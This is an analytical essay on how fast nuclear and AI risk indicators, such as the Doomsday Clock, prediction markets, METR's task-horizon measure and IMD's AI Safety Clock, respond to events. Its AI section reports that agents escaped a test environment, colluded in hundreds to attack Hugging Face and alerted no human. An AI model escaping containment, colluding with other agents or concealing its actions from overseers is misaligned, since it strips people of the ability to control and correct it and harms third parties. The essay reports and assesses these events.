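The 22% level is much harder to accept as a measure of the risk of nuclear war. According to TAG24's *Polymarket takes down shocking bet on nuclear detonation after widespread condemnation*, any detonation would have counted, including a test or an accident. The possibility of renewed American testing had been in the news for months, so some of the 22% may have reflected the chance of a test. Specialists in the 2024 survey gave a median estimate of only 1% for a deliberate detonation, excluding tests, by 2030.

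Thin trading is another possible explanation. Someone sure that the true chance was 2% could have bought "no" shares at 78 cents and expected to gain about 26% in ten months. In a large market, professional traders would compete for that return until the "yes" price fell. A market that attracted $10,000 on a normal day offers too little profit to interest them. Dustin Gouker, an analyst quoted in The Daily Dot, warned that a thinly traded market on this subject can send false signals.

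Even in a busy market, prices would be unreliable for very small probabilities. Suppose the true yearly risk is 0.5% and "yes" costs 3 cents. Correcting the price means buying "no" at 97 cents and waiting a year for an expected gain of 2.6%. If a savings account pays 4%, traders have no financial reason to do this unless the platform pays interest on the stake. The price can then stay at several times the true risk even if every trader acts rationally.

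Critics objected to more than the accuracy of Polymarket's market on nuclear detonation. The journalist David Sirota said it would let people make money from a nuclear attack when government insiders might be placing bets. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* cites a New York Times analysis which found that, on the day before the United States attacked Iran, people placed more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 each that it would strike within a day. At least 16 of the accounts made over $100,000. Futurism reported that Israel has also arrested citizens and reservists on suspicion of using classified information to bet on air strikes.

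Insider trading makes these markets more useful as warnings because prices respond sooner. A sudden rise caused by someone who has seen the orders could be the most informative signal. But it could also warn the other side that an attack is coming, and it rewards officials for betraying secrets. These harms seem too great for a signal that ordinary people couldn't distinguish from a rumour until afterwards.

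The more disturbing objection is that a bet gives someone a reason to cause the event. The nuclear market, with about $850,000 in total trading, was far too small to give anyone a reason to start a war. The worry is more realistic when a few officials control the event and more money is involved, as with the timing of an air strike. Traders had put more than $529 million into bets on an attack on Iran. US law prohibits wagers on war, terrorism and assassination, but it didn't cover Polymarket's international site. Metaculus bans questions that would reward illegal or harmful acts, and its forecasters have much less to gain.

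Polymarket defended its other Middle East markets by saying that people affected by the attacks had urgent questions that television news couldn't answer. This defense has some merit, since no clock or yearly survey would have helped them. But Polymarket removed its nuclear market on the fifth day of the war, when more people were looking at it than ever. An indicator can't be relied on in a crisis if its publisher may withdraw it under public pressure, even if its price moves quickly.

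No change to the trading rules would let a market measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. A "yes" share that pays $1 is worth the probability of the event multiplied by the chance that its owner can still collect and spend the money afterwards. If a trader thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely and would leave them a 50% chance of being paid, the share is worth 5 cents to them. A share in extinction is worth nothing, even to a trader who is certain that extinction is near. Unpaid forecasters face the same distortion, because the lowest permitted probability gets the best score in every future where anyone is left to calculate scores.

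Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still bet if the optimist pays first. The optimist might give the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay $200 in 2045 if humanity survives. The pessimist then doesn't need to collect winnings after an extinction, but the optimist has to trust that someone who expects to die will save enough to repay the debt.

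## Whether nuclear risk readings keep up with events

The Doomsday Clock has a long enough record to show how quickly its setters have responded to nuclear events. The table lists seven events or pairs of events and the next change of the hands after each. The Bulletin's history usually gives only the year for early changes, so the months for 1949 and 1963 come from History Hit's *What is the Doomsday Clock?* and from Hanes, who wrote about the Clock for the History Channel.

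| Event | When | Next change of the Clock | Lag | Part the event played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test | August 1949 | October 1949, 7 to 3 min | 1–2 months | Main reason |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | October 1963, 7 to 12 min | 12 months | Helped bring about the treaty behind the move |
| Soviet false alarm and NATO exercise | September and November 1983 | Start of 1984, 4 to 3 min | 2–3 months | None |
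| Indian and Pakistani tests | May 1998 | June 1998, 14 to 9 min | 1 month | Main reason |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine | February 2022 | January 2023, 100 to 90 s | 11 months | Main reason |
| India–Pakistan fighting | May 2025 | January 2026, 89 to 85 s | 8½ months | One of many reasons |
| Israeli and US strikes on Iran | June 2025 | January 2026, 89 to 85 s | 7 months | One of many reasons |

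In this table, the Clock's hands moved within a month or two of nuclear tests, but seven months or more after the wars and strikes of recent years. The people who set the Clock may react faster to weapons than to fighting, but their timetable also changed. In 1949 and 1998 they moved the hands when they saw fit, whereas by 2022 the January announcement had become routine. The three-month delay after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, is consistent with the change in timetable. But India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after their 1998 tests, and the hands stayed at nine minutes until 2002, which suggests a weaker response to fighting. With so few cases, both explanations are probably partly true.

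The lag also depends on which event it is measured from. The United States tested a hydrogen device in autumn 1952, and the Soviet Union followed about nine months later. Hanes dates the resulting move to September 1953, almost a year after the American test but about a month after the Soviet one.

### Cuba, 1962

The Clock had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He told the public on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

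The Bulletin's writers shared the general fear during the Cuban missile crisis. Wargowski (2022), in *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette*, recounts that the scientist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial on 24 October, at the height of the crisis. Bronson seems to be describing the same editorial in The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'*, where she says a colleague wrote on a plane, unsure whether anyone would publish the piece or whether the plane would have anywhere to land. The Bulletin ran its editorials on the crisis from December 1962 to February 1963, and the Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout.

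UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020) criticizes the Doomsday Clock but excuses it for not moving in October 1962, because the Cuban missile crisis ended too quickly and nobody at the Bulletin could have known about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who argued against using a nuclear torpedo. It adds that the Bulletin adjusts the hands only twice a year, but no such timetable existed in 1962. Rabinowitch decided alone, and he could have moved the hands on the cover of the December issue, the first to discuss the crisis.

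Rabinowitch next moved the hands in October 1963, back to 12 minutes to midnight. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Bronson's explanation is that the crisis had terrified both superpowers into serious arms control by the time the Bulletin reconsidered the setting. Someone who watched only the Clock would therefore have seen steady safety in the early 1960s, followed by an improvement.

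Rabinowitch's principle that the Doomsday Clock's hands show lasting danger is a good answer to Pinker's complaint about October 1962. It is less convincing for the months that followed, because a near miss is also evidence about lasting danger.

An observer in 1949 might have expected one such crisis every 50 years, with about the confidence of someone who had watched for 50 years and seen one. After 13 years without a crisis, they would put the chance at 1 in 63 a year. The events of October 1962 would raise it to 2 in 63, but their peaceful ending would lower the estimated chance that such a crisis becomes a nuclear war. If the observer had put that chance at one in three, with the confidence of someone who had seen three crises, one of which led to war, they would lower it to one in four. Multiplying the two estimates gives a nuclear war risk of about 0.5% a year before the crisis and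 0.8% after it, an increase of half.

For this observer, the treaty, the new hotline between Washington and Moscow and the leaders' greater caution would have to cut the danger by more than a third to justify setting the hands farther from midnight than in 1960. They may have. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the treaty as the first concrete progress in at least slowing the arms race. A different observer, who had always expected crises and doubted only that leaders could end them peacefully, might have felt reassured even before the treaty.

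To justify leaving the hands alone in December 1962, Rabinowitch needed a reason to think that the crisis had not revealed a greater lasting danger, and the treaty supplied one only the following August. The hands may have been in the right place until then, but his principle that crises pass isn't enough to show it.

### The hidden dangers of 1983

The Doomsday Clock stood at four minutes to midnight during two events in late 1983. On 26 September, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials may have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious that fear was.

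The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock to three minutes to midnight at the start of 1984. In a newsletter piece, *85 Seconds to Disaster*, former Canadian member of parliament Charlie Angus (2026) writes that the Clock moved forward in 1983, when brinkmanship had almost ended the world twice. The year is wrong, and that year's false alarm and military exercise can't have prompted the move. The false alarm stayed secret until the 1990s, and evidence of the Soviet reaction to the exercise emerged only gradually. The Bulletin (1984) cited the accelerating arms race and the almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers.

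The case still gives some support to a slow indicator. The Bulletin knew nothing about Petrov, but the hostility it described was part of what made a false alarm so dangerous that autumn. A government that expects an attack and has stopped talking to the other side is more likely to believe a faulty warning. An indicator of lasting danger can therefore move in the right direction even when the near misses are secret. The Clock did not detect Petrov's false alarm, however, since the Bulletin would have had the same reasons to move the hands if his shift had been uneventful.

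The 1984 editorial also makes Rabinowitch's principle harder to use as a general defence of the Clock. It described the situation as one of "extreme and immediate danger", which hardly fits an account of slow changes alone. A reader at the time could reasonably have taken three minutes to midnight as a warning about that year.

The Bulletin's history of 1995 begins with a near miss, the Norwegian rocket incident. According to the Bulletin, the incident mattered partly for political reasons. It strengthened American hard-liners' argument that a resurgent Russia could be as great a threat as the Soviet Union, and it dimmed hopes of large savings on defence. The Bulletin could take this near miss into account because the public knew about it.

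The Bulletin has not corrected its old readings to reflect secrets that came out later. Its list still gives seven minutes for October 1962 and four for September 1983, although historians now know far more about both. The list therefore shows what the setters believed at the time and is a poor guide to when the world was actually in most danger.

### One month in 1998, eleven in 2022

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. According to the Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Tests Move 'Doomsday Clock' Forward* (1998), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock from 14 minutes to midnight to nine on 11 June, 12 days after the last test. It's not clear that a faster indicator would have given an earlier warning, because India's tests surprised American intelligence.

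University of Chicago Magazine's *Apocalypse-not yet* reports that the directors, under their chairman Leonard Rieser, hoped the change would make people more aware of the continuing nuclear threat. The move was the largest towards midnight in 30 years and removed 36% of the time left on the Clock, while the 2023 move over Ukraine removed 10%. A large move made sense because two newly declared nuclear powers were a lasting change of the kind Rabinowitch had in mind. But the comparison with 2023 suggests that the size of a move does not reflect the danger of war at the time.

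The Board kept the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight on 20 January 2022 and mentioned Ukraine as a potential flashpoint. Russia invaded on 24 February. President Putin threatened to raise the alert level of his nuclear forces, and to use nuclear weapons first if NATO stepped in. Interfax's *Doomsday Clock keepers to meet this week to discuss Ukraine situation* reported on 2 March that the Board would meet within days. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then published *Bulletin Science and Security Board condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) on 7 March. The Board said the invasion had brought a "nightmare scenario to life", but it did not move the hands, explaining, "This is what 100 seconds to midnight looks like."

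The Board thus took 11 days to review the reading and 11 months to change it. The true lag is 11 days if January's setting already allowed for the war, and 11 months if it did not. Bronson told The Walrus that the setting did allow for it, because the Board had factored in the increasing tensions when it decided in 2021.

A board that thinks an invasion is likely but not certain should include part of the extra danger in its reading beforehand and add the rest when the invasion happens. If it thought the chance was 60%, for example, 40% of the adjustment would remain to be made. Only a board that had been sure of the invasion, or had thought it would add almost nothing to the danger, would have no reason to change its reading then.

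The other difficulty is that the Clock's hands hadn't moved since January 2020, well before Russia massed its troops around Ukraine. If the Board added anything for the growing tension, it must have subtracted about as much for improvements elsewhere. That is possible, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *At doom's doorstep* (2022) described a "mixed threat environment" and some hopeful developments in the previous year. But in that case, the combined reading hid a rise in nuclear danger just before the largest European war since 1945.

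Many readers who commented below the March statement were unconvinced. One, who introduced himself as a particle physicist, called 100 seconds a fantasy and thought the world was only seconds from midnight. Another approved of the decision because moving the Clock might have increased public anxiety. That same month, bin Talal and Waslekar (2022) argued that it might be necessary to set the Clock at one minute to midnight. Commenters aren't a representative sample, but these plainly expected the Clock to move in response to a war, whatever Rabinowitch had intended.

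The Board moved the Clock to 90 seconds on 24 January 2023, largely because of the "mounting dangers" of the war. "Mounting" suggests that the danger had grown since March, which would justify the delay, and American intelligence had become more worried by the autumn. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* also says that the war was eroding norms of international conduct, and the Board could have counted much of that damage in March because it dated from the day of the invasion.

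The moment that most alarmed Washington had probably passed by January. The 50% intelligence estimate applied only if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops in Kherson, but they withdrew across the Dnipro river in November 2022. The new setting came too late to indicate the chance of nuclear use in November. The war still had years to run, however, and as a judgement about the war as a whole, the setting was late only by the months in which the Board had known about the war and left the setting unchanged.

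### The conflicts of 2025

The Board explained its nuclear reasons for the 85-second setting more fully in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026). In Europe, Russia had continued its veiled nuclear threats and sent drones into NATO countries. Some Europeans had begun to discuss relying on French and British nuclear weapons for deterrence instead of American ones, and people in South Korea and Japan were also discussing relying less on the United States. The Board considered these debates dangerous in themselves because they might lead more countries to build nuclear weapons.

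India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours before a ceasefire in May 2025, with drones and missiles they had never used against each other. A weekly reading has only about an even chance of falling within so short a conflict, and a yearly reading has a 1% chance. The Board was mainly concerned with what would follow. It saw a continuing risk of another round of fighting and almost no communication between nuclear adversaries about avoiding war. This is consistent with 1963, when the hands moved away from midnight because governments had responded to a frightening crisis with a treaty. No such response followed in 2025.

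The attacks on Iran in June are harder to interpret. More than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was unaccounted for afterwards, enough for several weapons even without further enrichment. The Board counted the strikes as a bad sign, but admitted that it didn't know whether they had held back the Iranian programme or persuaded the country's leaders to pursue a bomb in secret.

The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists suggests that this uncertainty should matter little to a long-run reading. Treated as one person's answers, its medians put the chance of catastrophe by 2045 at 5% overall, 7.5% if Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 and about 4.2% if it doesn't. The overall forecast would rise to 5.5% if the strikes raised Iran's chance of a bomb from 25% to 40%, and fall to 4.5% if they cut it to 10%. Even a large error about Iran would change the risk over two decades only slightly,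 so a seven-month wait made very little difference to the accuracy of that kind of reading.

The Board also pointed to North Korea, which claimed to have tested a new intercontinental missile with a hypersonic delivery vehicle and announced a nuclear-powered submarine. The Board expected Russia to give more help to North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes, perhaps in return for the soldiers the country had sent to fight Ukraine. These developments are slow enough for a yearly review to keep up with. Bell went further than the Board's written analysis, saying in The Independent's *Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before* that on nuclear risks "nothing in 2025 trended in the right direction". The ceasefire in South Asia was surely an improvement, even if it may not last.

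### An early reading and a late one in 2026

The Bulletin took the end of New START into account before the treaty expired. The treaty capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026) reproduces the Bulletin's press release of 27 January, which listed the expiration among the reasons for the new Doomsday Clock setting. Putin had offered the previous September to observe the limits for another year, and Trump hadn't formally answered. The Board urged both governments to keep to the limits, exchange data and start negotiations at once.

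The claim to have allowed for an event in advance is much stronger here than it was for Ukraine. The expiry date was fixed and public, and only a last-minute agreement could have softened the effect. When the treaty lapsed nine days later, the Board had learned little since January, so it had no good reason to move the hands again. A late agreement would have been a surprise and would have justified moving them back.

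The Board could not have allowed for the war with Iran in the same way, because American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, 32 days after the announcement. The invasion of Ukraine began 35 days after the 2022 announcement. Both wars therefore started just after a yearly review, which is nearly the worst time for this schedule. It would be unfair to judge the schedule by these two cases alone, since a war that began in December would come only a few weeks before the next review. But wars can start at any time of year, so a yearly schedule can leave a long gap before the next review.

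The Clock still stood at 85 seconds to midnight on 29 November 2026, when Angus published his newsletter. If the next change comes in late January 2027, the lag for the Iran war will be about 11 months, as it was for Ukraine. Angus lists other possible causes of a wider war, including Putin's threat of a nuclear response to a blockade of Kaliningrad, which NATO had not imposed, and an attack that week on a Russian warship off Libya. He also cites a warning from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, that Russian sabotage could cause mass casualties. The newsletter is an opinion piece that treats the start of a third world war as a real possibility, so it is better evidence of alarm than of the chance that any of these would lead to nuclear war.

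The Board could reasonably have left the hands alone after February. It had already cited strikes on Iran among its reasons in January, and may have seen a second campaign as more of the same danger. It may also have wanted to see how the war ended, as Rabinowitch in effect did in 1962. But readers cannot tell from an unchanged setting whether the Board has considered a new war and found the setting still adequate, or hasn't met. The March 2022 statement removed that doubt about Ukraine in a few paragraphs. The Board could issue a similar notice every year at its usual June meeting, even if it moved the hands only in January.

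### What the faster readings showed

Faster indicators did respond within these episodes. The table compares them with the Clock in the three cases that offer the clearest comparison.

| Episode | Doomsday Clock | Faster readings | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | No change for 12 months, then away from midnight | The Geopolitical Risk Index, calculated later from old newspapers, spikes during the crisis | A settlement after 13 days |
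| Ukraine, 2022 | 10 seconds closer after 11 months | Eight forecasters gave odds of a nuclear attack on London in March; US intelligence gave a conditional 50% in the autumn | No nuclear use; Russia withdrew from Kherson |
| Iran, 2026 | No change after nine months | Sentinel gave a 38% chance of a US strike within two weeks; Polymarket reached 22% for a nuclear detonation that year | Strikes began five days after Sentinel's forecast; no nuclear use in the war |

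A daily count of newspaper articles would have missed the first six of the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, because newspapers could not report the missiles as a confirmed fact until Kennedy's speech. It would have missed Petrov's alarm in 1983 entirely. Newspapers did cover the Russian build-up for months before the invasion of Ukraine. Caldara and Iacoviello also publish separate counts for threats and acts, which helps because a rise in threats before any fighting may be a warning, while a rise in acts mainly confirms what people already know.

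A monthly figure can also hide a short crisis. If a daily index stood at 100 throughout May 2025 except for four days at 400, its average for the month would be 139, so the monthly series would show only a modest rise even though the daily index had quadrupled.

Sentinel's forecast for Iran was the most useful of the fast readings, but it concerned the start of a conventional war. Polymarket's 22% concerned nuclear weapons but is much harder to defend. In 2022, expert forecasters' estimates of the risk to London differed by a factor of four million, enough to support either leaving the city or staying.

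None of the fast readings turned out to precede nuclear use, but this is only weak evidence that they were too high. Suppose someone had given a 5% chance of nuclear use in each of five crises. The chance that all five would end without it is 0.95^5, or 77%, so that person would have expected this outcome. Someone who said one in three each time, the low end of Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis, would have given it only a 13% chance. The record is beginning to count against forecasters who give odds that high in every crisis, but it can't yet show whether 5% or 0.5% is more accurate.

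## Whether AI risk readings keep up with AI development

In nuclear history, crises interrupt long periods in which little changes, but AI has had no such quiet periods lately. When the Bulletin's Board discussed AI in November 2025, it was judging systems that developers would replace several times before the next review.

### The January statement and the events that followed

In the technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the Board was concerned that companies were using language models in critical processes even though the models still produced false information. Armed forces were also using AI in command and control. The head of US Strategic Command thought AI might become part of the systems that advise on nuclear weapons, but had promised that a human would always make the final decision. The Board replied that relying too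 heavily on a system nobody can inspect could still be a serious danger. It also expected AI to spread disinformation and noted that some researchers feared AI-designed pathogens.

Later events supported some of these concerns. According to IMD, the Pentagon told Anthropic in late February to remove its restrictions on military use or lose its contract, and the company refused. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to create biological weapons.

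In all these cases, people misuse AI or trust it too much. The Board's technology section did not cover AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, which became the main AI story of the second half of 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Taiwan's former digital minister Tang (2026) writes that hundreds of agents colluded and none tried to alert a human. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself.

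On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. This is roughly 12 times the rate implied by the LEAP specialists' 2% by 2050, even though they were judging a less extreme event, the death of a tenth of humanity.

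On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that the industry should control its pace, according to The Business Times. President Trump rejected the idea because it might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

The Board could not have foreseen the July attack, but the general danger of uncontrolled AI was already familiar, since IMD had built a clock around it in 2024. A broader statement in January would have helped readers interpret what happened in July, even if the Board had left its own clock at 85 seconds.

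The Board's chair, Holz, clearly took AI seriously by the autumn. He called it an "extremely urgent threat", according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. At a press conference in Seoul in September, he warned that AI could speed up decisions in a nuclear crisis and supply false information, according to The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026). The Bulletin's magazine also kept up with the subject, publishing *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) on 2 October. The article argues that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation.

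In Seoul, Bell described the Clock as an assessment of present conditions, but its setting that day was based on what the Board had known ten months earlier. She also defined midnight as the point at which "there is nothing left to do, nothing left to try to save humanity". This definition suits AI better than one based on a death toll, because people might permanently lose control of AI systems some time before anyone died. But midnight in this sense would be much harder to recognise, since experts would probably disagree about whether control was really lost.

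### How long each source takes

The table compares how quickly the main sources on AI can reflect an event.

| Source | When a new reading appears | Main delay | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | Every January | Up to a year | 85 seconds, announced in January and unchanged in late November |
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | When IMD decides; gaps so far of about two to seven months | Weeks to months | 18 minutes, set in March and unchanged on 5 September |
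| AI Safety Index | About every six months | The wait for an edition, plus about five weeks to produce it | Summer edition, with evidence up to 3 June |
| AI Impacts' survey | Every one to six years | 21 months from fieldwork to publication in the latest round | Published in September from answers given in December 2024 |
| LEAP panel | New questions every few months | Weeks | Spring survey on major risks |
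| Developers' system cards | With each important model | Testing time before release | Claude Opus 5.5 in September |

IMD could have moved its clock in response to the July attack. In March, it had named coordination between AI systems as a signal that might prompt its next move. Hundreds of agents coordinated the July attack on another company, yet the clock still showed 18 minutes on 5 September, eight weeks later. IMD may have decided that an attack during a test didn't count, or it may have been waiting for its next full review. It had reacted much faster to the Pentagon's ultimatum in late February, citing it among the reasons for moving the clock on 16 March, but that ultimatum happened to come just before a reading.

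The AI Impacts survey has the longest delay, at 21 months. AI's task horizon, the length of task it can complete, grows about 38-fold in that time if it doubles every four months. When the respondents answered, they had seen none of the systems that alarmed people in 2026. Their answers may still be reasonable estimates of long-run risk if they expected this growth, but the September publication date makes the answers look like a response to the summer's events.

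System cards appear quickly because developers have to report when they release a model. But each card covers one model, and the July attack took place during testing. The next card will cover what the developer chose to test, which may not include what went wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, supplements its full editions with shorter updates. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between them, the writers published two Key Updates, one in October 2025 on new abilities and what they meant for risk, and one in November on safeguards. They said one report a year was not enough because AI could change in important ways within months or even weeks.

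The Key Updates let the writers revise the parts of the report that were going out of date without rewriting the rest, though the first one still came almost nine months after the full report. A June notice from the Board could update its statement on AI in the same way.

Several new assessments appeared in the last months of 2026. In October a Lancet commission named 17 major threats to health over the next 75 years. It concluded that malicious use of AI and nuclear war could each lead to human extinction, though with a low probability, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The commission compared threats by the years of healthy life they might destroy, which helps governments set priorities but doesn't show whether the danger from AI had grown since the spring. The other new assessments measured how capable AI had become or forecast how soon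 it would become more capable.

### A measure at its limit

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% task horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

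This method works well when a model solves the short tasks and fails the long ones. If it also solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of tasks that take a person 16 hours, the longest in the test, so its odds of success are 7 to 3. If those odds halve each time the task length doubles, the curve crosses 50% at about 37 hours. If they fall by only a third with each doubling, it crosses at about 68 hours. The test results near 16 hours are the same in both cases, so the estimate depends on the assumed slope.

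METR reached this limit in spring 2026, when it listed the task horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and called any reading above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original measure had taken people eight hours or less. A model far stronger than Mythos Preview could have received much the same reading, so testing every new model within a day would not have solved this.

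Small technical choices also matter more near the limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of a mistake in how METR fitted the curve. The correction cut recent models' task horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

Changing the tasks can have larger effects. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. If horizons double every four months, a 55% increase equals about two and a half months of progress, yet GPT-5 had not changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

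The scale is uneven even within its range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, a steady doubling time can hide changes in how fast AI is improving.

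On 20 November METR published a new version of the measure, with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. METR's researchers say in the full title of the accompanying post that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Longer tasks allow the measure to register higher levels of ability, but checking how long they take people can require someone to work on a single task for weeks.

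The update also included tasks that a computer can't grade automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results matter for forecasts of runaway progress because choosing which experiment to run is a large part of research.

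Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than expected from METR's trend. This evidence is a useful check because real work includes unclear instructions and unfinished plans. But it covers only a few months, and employees may give the AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of its progress.

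### Two companies, two speeds

On 5 November METR published a different kind of reading, based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could keep accelerating, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the Infobae news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the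 speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

Anthropic has a capability threshold that depends on this number. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that they seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

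On METR's central figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That is short of the threshold of two, but two is well within METR's uncertainty, so the threshold may have been crossed. A developer that raises a model's level whenever it can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, would treat this one as crossed.

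METR published its findings a week after finishing its work at Anthropic. The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, about a year before publication. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a change in speed takes time to show up. Suppose an index normally gains one point a month, and any single score can be wrong by three points. If the pace of progress doubles, the index gains one extra point a month. The extra gain only equals the possible error after three months, and it takes nine months to reach three times that size. More frequent readings would help somewhat by averaging out errors, but one month of readings would still be too little to identify a new trend.

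A forecaster who had followed Anthropic's system cards would have had less reason to be shocked in November. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, six weeks before METR's report, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. These two figures and METR's shouldn't be read as a rising trend, since the first was a minimum and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

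Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR depends on companies for access, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. METR takes no money from the companies and disclosed the offer. The redactions seem the larger problem, because even an independent assessor can't persuade readers with evidence they can't see.

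Two weeks later, OpenAI released more detailed data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Its staff still found AI valuable, and many used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic may have pulled ahead in using AI for research, or one of the measurements may have been misleading. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

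An indicator that had moved sharply on 5 November might therefore have had to move part of the way back on 18 November. A board that meets yearly would see both reports before deciding, which is an advantage of moving slowly. But if the first report turned out to be right, governments that had waited for the January announcement would have lost time to act.

### Arrival dates that moved in opposite directions

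Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can change quickly, and they attract more attention than estimates of risk. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for "weakly general AI" moved later, to August 2028, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier. After METR's November report, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would be happening in 2027 "after all". He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that made the date famous.

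The two forecasts concern different events. Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a particular set of tests, so the date depends partly on whether anyone arranges those tests. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research, which could happen without anyone running them.

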